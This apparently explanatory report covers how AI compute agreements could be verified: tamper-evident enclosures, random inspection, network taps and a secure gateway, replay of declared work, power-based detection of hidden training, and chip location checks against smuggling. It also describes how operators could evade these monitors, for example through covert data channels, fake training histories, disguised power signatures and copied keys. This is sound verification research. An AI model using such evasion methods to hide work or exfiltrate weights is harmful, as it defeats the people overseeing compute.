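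**Cooling.** A barrier between a chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. Alternatively, the cooling plate can go inside the barrier, with pipes running through the wall. The coolant inside could also circulate in a closed loop and pass its heat to a second loop at the wall, so that no liquid crosses. Air cooling requires openings, which Petrie and Aarne propose filling with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. They also propose using radio waves to detect changes in the foam. At up to 1,200 watts each, the GPUs in a rack of 72 would produce up to 86,400 watts of heat, so a rack-sized enclosure would need a large flow of coolant through its wall.

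**Repairs.** For security, it would be best never to open an enclosure after sealing it, but AI hardware fails too often for this to be easy. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. It attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. If that share applied to all 466, there would have been about 363 hardware faults:

(363 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) = 0.15 faults per chip per year

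A single-chip enclosure would have a fault about once every six and a half years, and a rack of 72 chips would have about 11 faults a year. These rates are rough upper estimates, and many faults clear when staff restart the machine. If every fault permanently disabled a chip, a sealed rack would lose 15% of its chips in a year.

Spare chips in the enclosure could take over when others fail, as spare memory cells do in solid-state drives. This suits the NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches. Spares work less well in a grid like the one that joins Google's AI chips, because a dead chip also disrupts the routes between its neighbors. For pods, Harack and colleagues consider having one of the verifier's inspectors attend each repair, but they leave open how much this would slow the work.

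**False alarms.** Suppose a data center has 7,200 chips and each enclosure raises one false alarm every ten years. With one enclosure per chip, the data center would have 720 false alarms a year, or about two a day. With one enclosure per rack of 72 chips, it would have ten a year. Each of those would stop 72 chips, so the same number of chips would be affected, but a training run that used the whole data center would be interrupted far less often. (In practice, a larger enclosure with more sensors might raise alarms more often.) If every alarm destroyed the chips inside, the data center would lose a tenth of its chips each year with either size of enclosure. Enclosures that destroy chips therefore need a much lower rate of false alarms than those that only erase keys.

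Data must be encrypted wherever it leaves the enclosure, and the overhead falls as the enclosure grows. If the enclosure covers only the die, traffic to the memory outside needs encryption, which adds the most overhead. If it also covers the memory, the fast links to other chips still need encryption. If it covers a whole pod, only the much slower network traffic does.

### Inspecting a random sample

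An inspector may not have time to examine every enclosure. Suppose the data center has 7,200 separately enclosed chips, of which the operator has altered 1%, or 72. The formula for sampling logged work applies here too. If the inspector picks 300 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is about:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

The number needed depends mainly on the fraction altered, so 300 would give nearly the same result in a data center ten times as large.

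The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes every altered device. If a skilled repair of the seal fools the inspector half the time, the chance of detection falls to 78%, and the sample would have to double to about 600 to bring it back up. The verifier also has to choose the sample from a complete list of devices. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator might report altered devices as lost, so the verifier should treat a missing device as a possible violation.

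Enclosure size affects how likely a sample is to catch tampering. If the same 7,200 chips were in 100 sealed racks, the operator could alter 72 chips by opening one rack. A sample of 30 racks would include that rack only 30% of the time, but checking the outside of all 100 might be practical.

Sampling works poorly when one altered device is enough to cheat. If the operator has altered one chip out of 7,200, a sample of 300 has only a 4% chance of including it. Twelve monthly inspections with fresh samples would raise the chance to 40%, and a single inspection would have to cover 6,840 chips to reach 95%. In an example from Harack and colleagues, one modified device inside a pod lets an outsider read large amounts of unencrypted data. A signing key stolen from one device could do similar damage if the verifier accepted that device's statements about a whole job. Sampling is better suited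 to rules that an operator can evade only by altering many chips, such as a license on each chip in a large training run.

### A container at a secret location

Armed forces may refuse any inspection that reveals where their computers are, because an enemy could then attack the computers. Harack and colleagues propose a way to verify such computers without revealing their location. Engineers from both sides would inspect the hardware together at a shared facility, seal it in a standard shipping container, and switch on its monitoring. The operator could then take the container anywhere. It would report to the verifier through the operator's own network to hide where the signals came from. If the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the operator would have to bring the container back for inspection.

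Shipping containers are common and look alike. A single container could hold a useful amount of computing power without needing rare infrastructure that would give away its location.

For the verifier, this is a much harder case than a sealed rack in a known building. Until the container returns, no inspector can check its seals and the operator can work on it in private, so the verifier has to rely on the keys and sensors inside. The proposal calls for separate keys in the chips, pods, network switches and monitoring equipment. A state might steal one key given enough time, but breaking several systems without setting off an alarm would probably be much harder. If the operator refused to return the container, the verifier would know that something was wrong but could not stop the chips from running unless the enclosure disabled them.

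The monitoring could also reveal the container's location. A verifier might set off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and check when the container's sensors registered it. Seismic waves travel through the Earth's crust at roughly 6 kilometers per second, so readings accurate to a tenth of a second would give the distance from the source to within about a kilometer. A few such events in different places would locate the container. If the readings were accurate only to a minute, the uncertainty would be about 360 kilometers. The sensors could still react to a break-in within milliseconds, as long as only coarsely timed reports left the container. Harack and colleagues also suggest shielding, and analyzing the data only with software that the operator has examined.

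Repairs are another problem, since a container with a broken part has to travel to the shared facility or keep running without that part. At the rate estimated from Meta's figures, a container with two racks would have a hardware fault about every 16 days. It would need many spare chips, or software that kept working as chips failed.

Even with these protections, a military might not agree to record every byte that its computers exchange. Harack and colleagues, who call the whole proposal highly speculative, think that less detailed data could still reassure the other side. They also describe a narrower agreement, in which containers may run only existing models and all major training takes place in large data centers at known locations. A state that broke this agreement would put its training centers at risk of attack, but would probably keep some of its hidden computers.

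## Network taps, power sensors and inspection at the data center

A verifier who doesn't trust the AI chips can gather evidence from devices around them. Network taps copy or fingerprint the data on a cable, and analog sensors measure physical quantities such as electric current. The chips are then outside the trust boundary, so the evidence is reliable as long as the taps, sensors and walls around the cluster are sound.

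### One declared job, step by step

Suppose the company in the example declares that one of its clusters used an approved model to answer two million customer messages on Monday. A verifier could check this as follows.

1. A tap on the cluster's cables computes a hash of each group of packets, the small units in which networks send data. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, who records when each one arrives.
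2. The company keeps the originals: the messages, the answers, and the model version and settings that produced them.
3. Days later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The company has to deliver the matching originals to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both parties secure.
4. The trusted cluster hashes the originals and compares the results with the hashes from Monday.
5. It runs the approved model on the same messages and compares the answers.
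6. The verifier adds up the computing that the declared jobs needed and compares the total with what power readings suggest the chips did.

The hash comparison would expose a company that rewrote its records on Tuesday. Re-running the messages would expose answers from an unapproved model. If the company trained a secret model on idle chips and kept it in the building, only the power comparison could reveal the training.

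The company needs an index of what each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If a 120-token answer goes out before a 70-token answer, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work to check each one. If a single hash covered a whole month, the trusted cluster would have to repeat that month's work to check it.

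Random checks need little computing. If the company had falsified 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. At 150 tokens each, the challenges would total 480,000 tokens. One GPU could generate these in four minutes at 2,000 tokens per second, the rate Cankaya and colleagues assume. Real replays would take longer because the cluster may have to repeat other customers' requests that the chip processed at the same time. Even so, a trusted cluster could be far smaller than the data center it checks.

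In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the trusted cluster's computers, and the operator controls what leaves the room. The operator's guards can block radio signals, supervise the staff, and check that nobody takes out a storage device. Harack and colleagues combine a shared facility of this kind with simple verification hardware in the data centers. They think this combination could make rules about data-center computing verifiable within a few years, given a serious effort.

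### Taps between chips and taps at the edge

Baker and colleagues consider the links between individual AI chips the hardest to tap, because these links are the fastest and their designs are often proprietary. Links between servers use more open, modular parts, but a tap that recorded everything on one of them would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so the tap would have to keep random samples or process the data as it passed.

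An internal tap can record the programs sent to the chips and the data that the chips exchange. These records help detect hidden training, because chips that train a model together must keep exchanging gradients, while chips that only run a model for customers do not. The verifier could re-run a sample of the recorded programs to check that each instruction does what the operator claims. It would then have to show that the logs as a whole are consistent only with the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

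Nvidia's recent confidential computing modes, which help a verifier who trusts the chip, encrypt the links between GPUs. A verifier who doesn't trust the chip might tap those links instead, but the tap would record unreadable data unless the operator turned the feature off or released the keys to a computer it supervises.

A tap at the edge of the building needs no change to the servers, but it misses traffic that stays inside. If an operator secretly trained a model with 70 billion parameters, the tap would detect nothing until the operator tried to send out the 140-gigabyte model file. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their edge tap is meant to stop an operator from exporting the results of hidden work and does not directly stop the work.

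How much this matters depends on the size of the result. Cankaya and colleagues argue that almost all useful output is much too large to leak through the tiny channels that remain. A short answer to a research question might be an exception, and they leave hidden work with small but important results for further study. The company could also use a secret model inside the building to answer its customers, but re-running the messages on the declared model should then give different answers from the ones customers received.

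### A gateway without a shared processor

An operator could build a tap that omits some of the data, and a verifier could build one that steals data. The Secure Gateway Device, a design that Cankaya and colleagues published in June 2026, needs no processor that both sides trust. Each side relies on its own components and receives a copy of what the other side's components send through optical splitters (passive parts that divide a beam of light).

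1. Encrypted traffic from outside reaches the data center's front-end gateway, which decrypts it. The device sits just behind this gateway, so it can read the contents.
2. A component called an active warden overwrites every free choice in the packet headers, such as port numbers, with random values.
3. Both parties help to generate these values. Each commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two numbers, so neither party can steer the result.
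4. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
5. A hash processor fingerprints the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate fiber.
6. A splitter on that fiber lets the operator confirm that only correct hashes leave. The operator also controls the timing of the hashes, and the verifier uses another splitter to check that the operator hasn't changed them.

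Anyone who can choose a value in a header can use it to send a message. For example, a customer's computer can send one bit with each connection by choosing between port 5000 and port 5001. At 1,000 connections per second, that is about 10 megabytes a day.

Cankaya and colleagues sized the system for 100,000 GPUs that answer customers at full speed. They assumed that each token travels in its own packet of about 200 bytes, which is very wasteful and so gives a high estimate:

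100,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, per second

Twelve hashing circuits could handle about 410 gigabits per second and would take up 13% of a programmable chip that costs around $4,000. Over a year, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of original data. This would take 45,000 hard drives at about €500 each. The drives alone, without servers or backup copies, would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data center. The verifier would need 200 petabytes of storage if the device hashed every packet separately, or 2 petabytes if it hashed them in groups of 100.

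Grouping also protects customers' privacy. A verifier can't reverse a hash, but it could hash every likely message and look for a match. A typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so a single token in a standard wrapper would be trivial to guess from its hash. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing many packets together.

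Keeping every customer's messages for a year creates a privacy risk. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could select hashes soon after they arrive, so that the operator keeps only the matching originals. But an operator that learned the selection while still working might change its later answers. Large customers could also store their own messages and produce them on request.

Nobody has yet built the complete device. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times slower than the full system would need to run. They note that other engineers have built traffic-cleaning devices that handle 100 gigabits per second, and that stock exchanges already use similar taps. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively cheap parts. Security specialists would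 still have to test the device by attacking it.

Some channels would remain. An operator could cut an answer short at a chosen word and blame a hardware failure. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs might have 96 genuine failures a day, and each could hide about 13 bits, for a total of roughly one kilobit a day. The design also doesn't restrict messages into the data center, since customers can write whatever they like. The largest leak is in the answers themselves, because the trusted cluster can't always reproduce them exactly.

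### Why the same computation gives different numbers

Computers round most of the numbers in AI calculations, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it at 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among many circuits and may combine the parts in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words a model picks, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

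Baker and colleagues identify six causes of mismatched answers and a remedy for each.

| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The program picks words partly at random | Record the seed that generates the random numbers |
| The model handles a message differently depending on others in the same batch | Re-run the whole batch |
| Rounding depends on the order of operations | Use whole-number arithmetic, or fix the order |
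| Numbers exceed the allowed range and stick at its limit | Let them wrap around, as a clock does after 12 |
| The two parties' programs round in different ways | Agree on one method |
| The hardware makes a rare error | Repeat any calculation with a large mismatch |

The verifier could instead tolerate small mismatches, but an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from earlier research that this would leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full speed:

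200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator who controlled all the answers could export a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, but it makes exact replay worth some effort.

Exact replay has become more practical. Cankaya and colleagues cite tests in which the same hardware, programs and batch size gave bit-for-bit identical results. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek released programs in 2026 that keep a large production model's results the same whatever the batch, apparently with little loss of speed. For a replay, the operator would have to record the contents of each batch, the program versions, the random seeds, and how it divided the model among its chips.

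The trusted cluster would probably need the same kind of chip, which the verifier may suspect has a backdoor. Cankaya and colleagues propose putting taps around those chips too, or emulating their arithmetic in software. Emulation could be very slow, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs about 10,000 times as much as using it, which would limit emulation to very small samples.

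### Re-running training and catching fakes

To check a training run, the trusted cluster takes two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and repeats the training between them. If the result closely matches the second checkpoint, this shows that the declared code and data can produce it from the first, but does not prove that the company used them.

For example, the company might train a model on forbidden data and then write a false history for it. Its "training" code could copy the finished weights from a file disguised as data, giving the same result every time the verifier ran it. The company could also join pieces of two different runs, leaving a single false step that a random sample would probably miss.

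Baker and colleagues list tests that make a training history harder to fake. The verifier can require a random starting point and a random data order, which defeats tricks that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. It can test whether each checkpoint has partly memorized the most recent training data. It can also run tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Researchers have tried these tests only on a limited scale, and a clever operator might find a trick that evades all of them.

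An operator may also exaggerate its declared work to hide undeclared work. It could declare the same job twice or pad its code with calculations the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for near-duplicate jobs, scanning the code for useless calculations, and asking for intermediate results as well as final answers. They expect the useless calculations to be the hardest to detect.

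Recording intermediate results can also reduce the computation needed for checking. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that divides a model's layers into blocks and records hashes of the values passed between them. A checker can later repeat one small block instead of the whole calculation. AFTUNE does this in a trusted execution environment, so the checker still has to trust that hardware's manufacturer. A trusted cluster could presumably use the same records without that drawback.

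### Whether the declared work accounts for the power

Hashes and replays test what the company declared. To find out whether the chips did anything else, the verifier needs an independent estimate of their total work. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting and describe three methods:

- count the hours that chips were active, and assume that the company ran its declared jobs efficiently;
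- estimate the number of operations from the power the chips used;
- check that the pattern of each chip's power use fits a declared type of work.

The first method depends on the chips' utilization, which is the share of their peak speed that goes into useful calculations. Take a declared training run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations on chips with a peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 50% utilization, it would need:

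(6.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 3,600) = 1.75 million chip-hours

A data center with 7,200 chips has about 5.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier assumed 50% utilization, it would expect the run to take 1.75 million, and the company would have to explain the other 3.4 million with other jobs or idle time. If an honest company managed only 40% utilization, the run would take 2.19 million chip-hours, and 440,000 of them would look suspicious, about as many as 600 chips provide in a month. If the verifier assumed 40% and the company secretly reached 50%, the company could hide the same amount. The verifier could help honest operators become more efficient, but a government may not want to give that help to a rival.

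Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how well power measurements limit the amount of hidden work. On an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, the energy used per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Even when the verifier can confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation may use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Calculations with zeros, for instance, use less energy than calculations with varied data because they switch fewer transistors.

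An operator can run its declared job on cheap data while the verifier has to allow for expensive data. The difference leaves energy for hidden work. The chip's background power use adds another 41.2 watts of uncertainty. If the declared job uses 42% of the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second, it performs 131 trillion. For one second:

(2.19 − 1.10) picojoules × 131 trillion + 41.2 joules = 184 joules

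184 joules ÷ 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation = 361 trillion hidden operations

That is 116% of the chip's peak. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast. This is the worst case, because a smaller declared job would leave less spare energy and a larger one would leave less free time on the chip.

Every assumption in the calculation favors the operator, including the figure of 0.51 picojoules, which comes from operations on zeros that produce nothing useful. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy of honest and cheating runs and hid work equal to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity. A power meter alone therefore leaves a lot of room for cheating. The table gives the limits they calculated as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row includes the conditions in the rows above it.

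| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of peak |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as measured parts of a real language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

Re-running the work gives this improvement only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed. Otherwise, the limit stays near 100%, and Kimpson and colleagues say no current method of observing the clock is ready for use. Their readings came from the chip's own energy counter, and the 34% figure assumes a small difference between the two parties' hardware. They give no limit for a whole facility, but if 5.9% held across 7,200 chips, the company could hide the work of about 425 of them.

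### Detecting training from the building's power

Chips that train a model together calculate and then pause to exchange results, roughly once a second. When thousands of chips do this in step, the whole building's power use rises and falls with them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this cycle as it speeds up and slows down, using a meter that takes only two readings per second.

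When the operator did not try to hide training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Kimpson and colleagues then tested eight ways of hiding the pulse. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each training step drastically, which hid training in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small training experiments, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

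All the power recordings were simulated. The main results assume that power supplies and any energy storage pass the pulse on to the meter unchanged. Other machines with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm. The method is promising for large, synchronized training runs, but it needs a test at a real data center.

A meter like this has to be at a known site, and a hidden data center is much harder to recognize from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, which the electricity company can see but which looks like many other industrial loads. The owner could also generate its own power. The telltale exchange of training data stays on the internal network, where foreign intelligence agencies can't intercept it from outside.

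### Recognizing declared work from a chip's current

A current probe on each chip gives much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp's software learned from labeled examples of training, so its success depended partly on whether they had anticipated how the operator would disguise the work. The signature check that Kimpson published in November 2026 avoids this problem because it learns only from declared work.

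The declared work consisted of reading customers' prompts, generating answers and idling. One of Kimpson's five disguises alternated training with answering requests, and another ran both at once as separate programs. The other three varied the timing of the training steps, padded them, or lowered the chip's power limit. The check caught nearly all of the disguised training. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the five-second stretches spent generating answers and 0.1% of those spent idle. The continuous monitor raised an alarm only when three of five successive stretches looked wrong, so that a single odd reading would not trigger it.

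There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but only 29 minutes of that time involved generating answers, so the true rate for that work could be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, monitoring 7,200 chips would produce about 820 an hour. A verifier would need a much lower rate or an automatic way to sort the alarms.

An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor was in alarm almost continuously when the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs, and it flagged a training run that discarded all its results. A company with a few standard services may be able to declare every type of work, but this would be much harder for a cloud provider whose customers run whatever they like.

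The recordings of declared work have to be complete and up to date. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the check flagged all prompt reading as suspicious. With brief recordings from one day, it flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Mistakes in the recordings can also go unnoticed. In one test, the recordings used to teach the detector what was normal left out idling, but those used to set its alarm threshold included it. The detector treated idling as abnormal, which raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all 188 hidden training episodes, and it raised no false alarms.

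The verifier can check for this fault by running known training on the chip. The faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of it, while the working one flagged all of it. But ordinary training is a weak test, because disguised training may look much more like declared work. The best-disguised run was only slightly above the alarm threshold, and Kimpson did not include the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with.

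The sensors do not need to be very fast. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 10 million readings per second, but their software performed almost as well when they kept only one reading in 256. The difficulty is the number of sensors. Baker and colleagues note that precise accounting could require one for every chip, or millions in total. One per rack would be cheaper but less exact.

### Inspectors, inventories and the perimeter

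Taps and sensors cover only the equipment the verifier knows about. An inspector with an inventory can confirm how many chips are in the building, which models they are, and whether the declared cables connect them. The chip count sets the total for compute accounting, so 500 unlisted chips could do forbidden work without changing that total. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The cooling equipment provides a further check, because it has to remove about as much heat as the metered power produces.

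Nuclear inspections offer a model for protecting the operator's secrets. The operator's staff accompany the inspectors, who read the instruments on site so the data doesn't have to leave the building. The operator could also take apart a random sample of the verifier's sensors to look for spying equipment.

But inspectors learn little about what the chips compute. They see the same racks and cables whether the chips are running a model for customers or training one, and the operator can change the software within seconds of their leaving. Inspections therefore work best for checking things that change slowly, such as the number of chips, the wiring and the seals.

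Inspections also take a lot of labor to repeat. If finding and identifying a chip took five minutes, a full count of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would take about 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 inspectors. Checking a random sample would take less time, but chips can move between visits. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspecting a few giant sites would not be enough.

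*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes two precedents for inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and the host has no right to refuse. No country has used that power, so it offers little evidence of how a surprise inspection of a rival's data center would go. Scher also cites an estimate that about half the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. Inspecting large data centers would do little to enforce a ban on research at that scale.

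Checking the perimeter is one of the most valuable tasks for inspectors at the sites they do visit, because an edge tap is useless if the operator has a second, untapped cable. Harack and colleagues propose a "digital perimeter," a closed boundary at which devices fingerprint all the traffic that crosses it. Inspectors can trace every cable through the wall to a gateway, and cameras can monitor for new ones between visits. A perimeter around each pod would also make it harder for the company to join clusters it had declared separate.

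Equipment at the perimeter could limit the speed of traffic as well as record it, an idea that Cankaya and colleagues credit to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Customers' messages are small, but in ordinary training across several pods, the pods may have to exchange about as much data as the whole model at every step. With a 140-gigabyte model and a limit of one gigabyte per second, each exchange would take 140 seconds, while a training step normally takes about one second. Developers could get around this with training methods that exchange data less often, so the limit would slow hidden training across pods but not rule it out.

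A wall around a data center can't stop every signal. Cankaya and colleagues warn that computers can send data through radio waves, power lines or even changes in heat, and that the operator controls the building. Shielding and filters can reduce these channels, but the operator's staff may be trying to keep one open. A slow channel may be of little use for moving a large file such as a trained model. Someone could carry the file out on a drive much faster, so the perimeter has to cover people as well as cables.

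## Checking where a chip is, at several depths

An exporting state may only want to know whether a chip is still in the country that bought it, not what the chip computes. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved many there through other countries. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. Ansari points out that export controls assume someone can detect this diversion after the sale but provide no way to do it. O'Gara and colleagues note that a location check would also let an honest owner show that its chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer.

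Proposals for this one task range from a signed form to a special circuit, so it is a convenient way to compare placements.

### Timing a signed reply

Satellite navigation works poorly for locating chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and that an operator could feed the receiver false signals. The main alternative is delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, which relies on trusted servers at known places, called landmarks.

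1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against that chip's public key.
4. It multiplies half the elapsed time by the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The chip can't be farther away than the result.

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in empty space and about 200 in optical fiber. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction:

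5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometers at light speed

5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers through fiber

The lower figure holds only if the whole route is fiber. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, so a smuggler with a chain of radio links could place a chip 1,400 kilometers away and still answer in time. A verifier who wants a firm limit has to use 1,500 kilometers.

Most chips will be much closer to the landmark than the light-speed limit. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment delays packets, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometers to the limit. If a chip in the same building as the landmark took 10 milliseconds to sign, its limit would be 1,500 kilometers. A slow reply therefore doesn't show that a chip has moved. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Grunewald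 describes the result as a way to "rule out that the chip is further away."

Delays can only make the chip look farther away. The operator can slow a reply down, but it can't make a signal travel faster than light, and it can't prepare the signature early because it doesn't know the random number in advance. If the verifier subtracted the usual signing time, say 4 milliseconds, to get a tighter limit, and a smuggler found a way to sign almost instantly, the chip could be 600 kilometers beyond that limit.

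For many countries, a rough limit is enough. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 kilometers away. A round trip over direct fiber would take about 3 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, and the mainland is farther. A signal would need at least 13 milliseconds to get to Hainan and back, so any faster reply rules out both Hainan and the mainland. If the chip is where the company declared it, the reply has about 10 milliseconds to spare for detours and signing.

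Location is harder to verify in countries that border China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from the border, so a chip would have to reply within about 0.9 milliseconds even to a landmark in the city. Adding landmarks in other cities would help somewhat, because the chip has to be within the distance limits of all of them. But the time the chip takes to sign its reply widens every limit, and a chip that signs too slowly would fail the test at any distance.

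### What a copied key does to the test

The clock measures the distance to whatever signed the random number. If a smuggler copies the chip's key onto an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer can answer in 3 milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen. The signature is genuine and the timing is correct, so the answer passes the landmark's check.

Without the key, the smuggler would have to forward each random number from Kuala Lumpur to the real chip, and the extra distance would cause a detectable delay. Because each chip has its own key, the smuggler also can't leave one chip behind to answer for the others. To move 1,000 chips, the smuggler would have to obtain 1,000 keys separately, unless a firmware flaw let the same method work on all of them.

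Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. The worry is reasonable because attacks in 2025 recovered signing keys from server processors with cheap equipment, though they did not expose the keys inside GPUs. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. In small-scale tests, their early version recognized previously measured GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. To replace keys in a location check, it would also have to pick out one chip among hundreds of thousands and resist a computer that imitates the measurements. It would have to be fast too, since taking a tenth of a second to collect a fingerprint would widen the distance limit by 15,000 kilometers.

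A smuggler may keep a chip off the internet instead of trying to fake its location. The chip then never answers the landmark server, and the check shows only that it didn't respond. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that delay-based checks also reveal little about chips in transit or in a warehouse. Someone therefore has to keep a list of chips that should be answering and follow up on those that don't.

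That can still narrow the search a great deal. Suppose a country has imported 100,000 chips, smugglers have taken 500, and 2,000 of the rest are silent because they are in storage or under repair. The smuggled chips make up one in 200 of all the chips but one in five of the 2,500 silent ones.

### Five ways to check, from a form to a circuit

The table orders the methods roughly by how close to the chip's circuits the evidence comes from.

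| Method | Source of the evidence | What a smuggler has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Company certification | The owner's records | The honesty of the company, or its stock controls |
| Facility inspection | An inspector's count | The count, by borrowing chips for the visit or substituting look-alikes |
| Operator-run software | A program on the operator's computers | The program, on machines the smuggler may control |
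| Signed replies from firmware | The chip's key and the landmark's clock | The key of each diverted chip, or the firmware that guards the keys |
| Dedicated hardware | A protected signing circuit and the landmark's clock | The tamper protection, or the bond between the circuit and the AI chip |

**Company certification** needs no equipment at the verifier's end. A draft of the Chip Security Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would accept periodic certifications from U.S.-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, if the Secretary of Commerce first determines that the company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. Certification suits a large cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad and already knows where its equipment is. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (2025) cites two sources who said that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips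 for security. A certification from a shell company set up to resell chips would be nearly worthless.

**Inspections** don't rely on what the owner reports, but they show where the chips are only on the day of the visit. A smuggler could rent chips from a neighbor for that day, or fill racks with older chips under false labels. Inspectors could guard against false labels by having each chip sign a random number on the spot, and against borrowed chips by arriving without notice. Rehman criticizes the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, which would allow visits on a known schedule. Video inspections cost less, but IAPS warns that the operator can stage them, for example with AI-generated video.

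**Operator-run software** can report every day without site visits. Nvidia announced one such tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips across several data centers. It confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for its customers outside the United States that are "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Fleet Intelligence verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

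How much an auditor can conclude from such a tool depends on where its data comes from. A signature from the GPU's key would make the chip's identity hard to fake. If the location came from the computer's internet address, a smuggler could fake it by routing traffic through another country. The requirement also applies only to Nvidia's customers. A buyer who resells the chips can switch the software off, and the auditor then receives no response, just as with an unanswered ping.

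**Signed replies from firmware** combine the chip's existing key with a clock the operator can't alter. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, using the remote attestation those chips already support. The method can therefore be retrofitted. Because the distance is measured entirely outside the chip, the operator gains nothing by altering the chip's counters or memory, and only the key and the code that uses it have to be placed deep.

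**Dedicated hardware** could sign faster and guard the key better. A circuit that always answered within a tenth of a millisecond would add only 15 kilometers to the limit, which would make a check in Hanoi much more practical. But if the location device is separate and can work without the GPU, the smuggler can leave the device in Malaysia and ship the GPU to China. To prevent this, the designer would have to put the circuit on the GPU die or make the GPU unable to run without the device.

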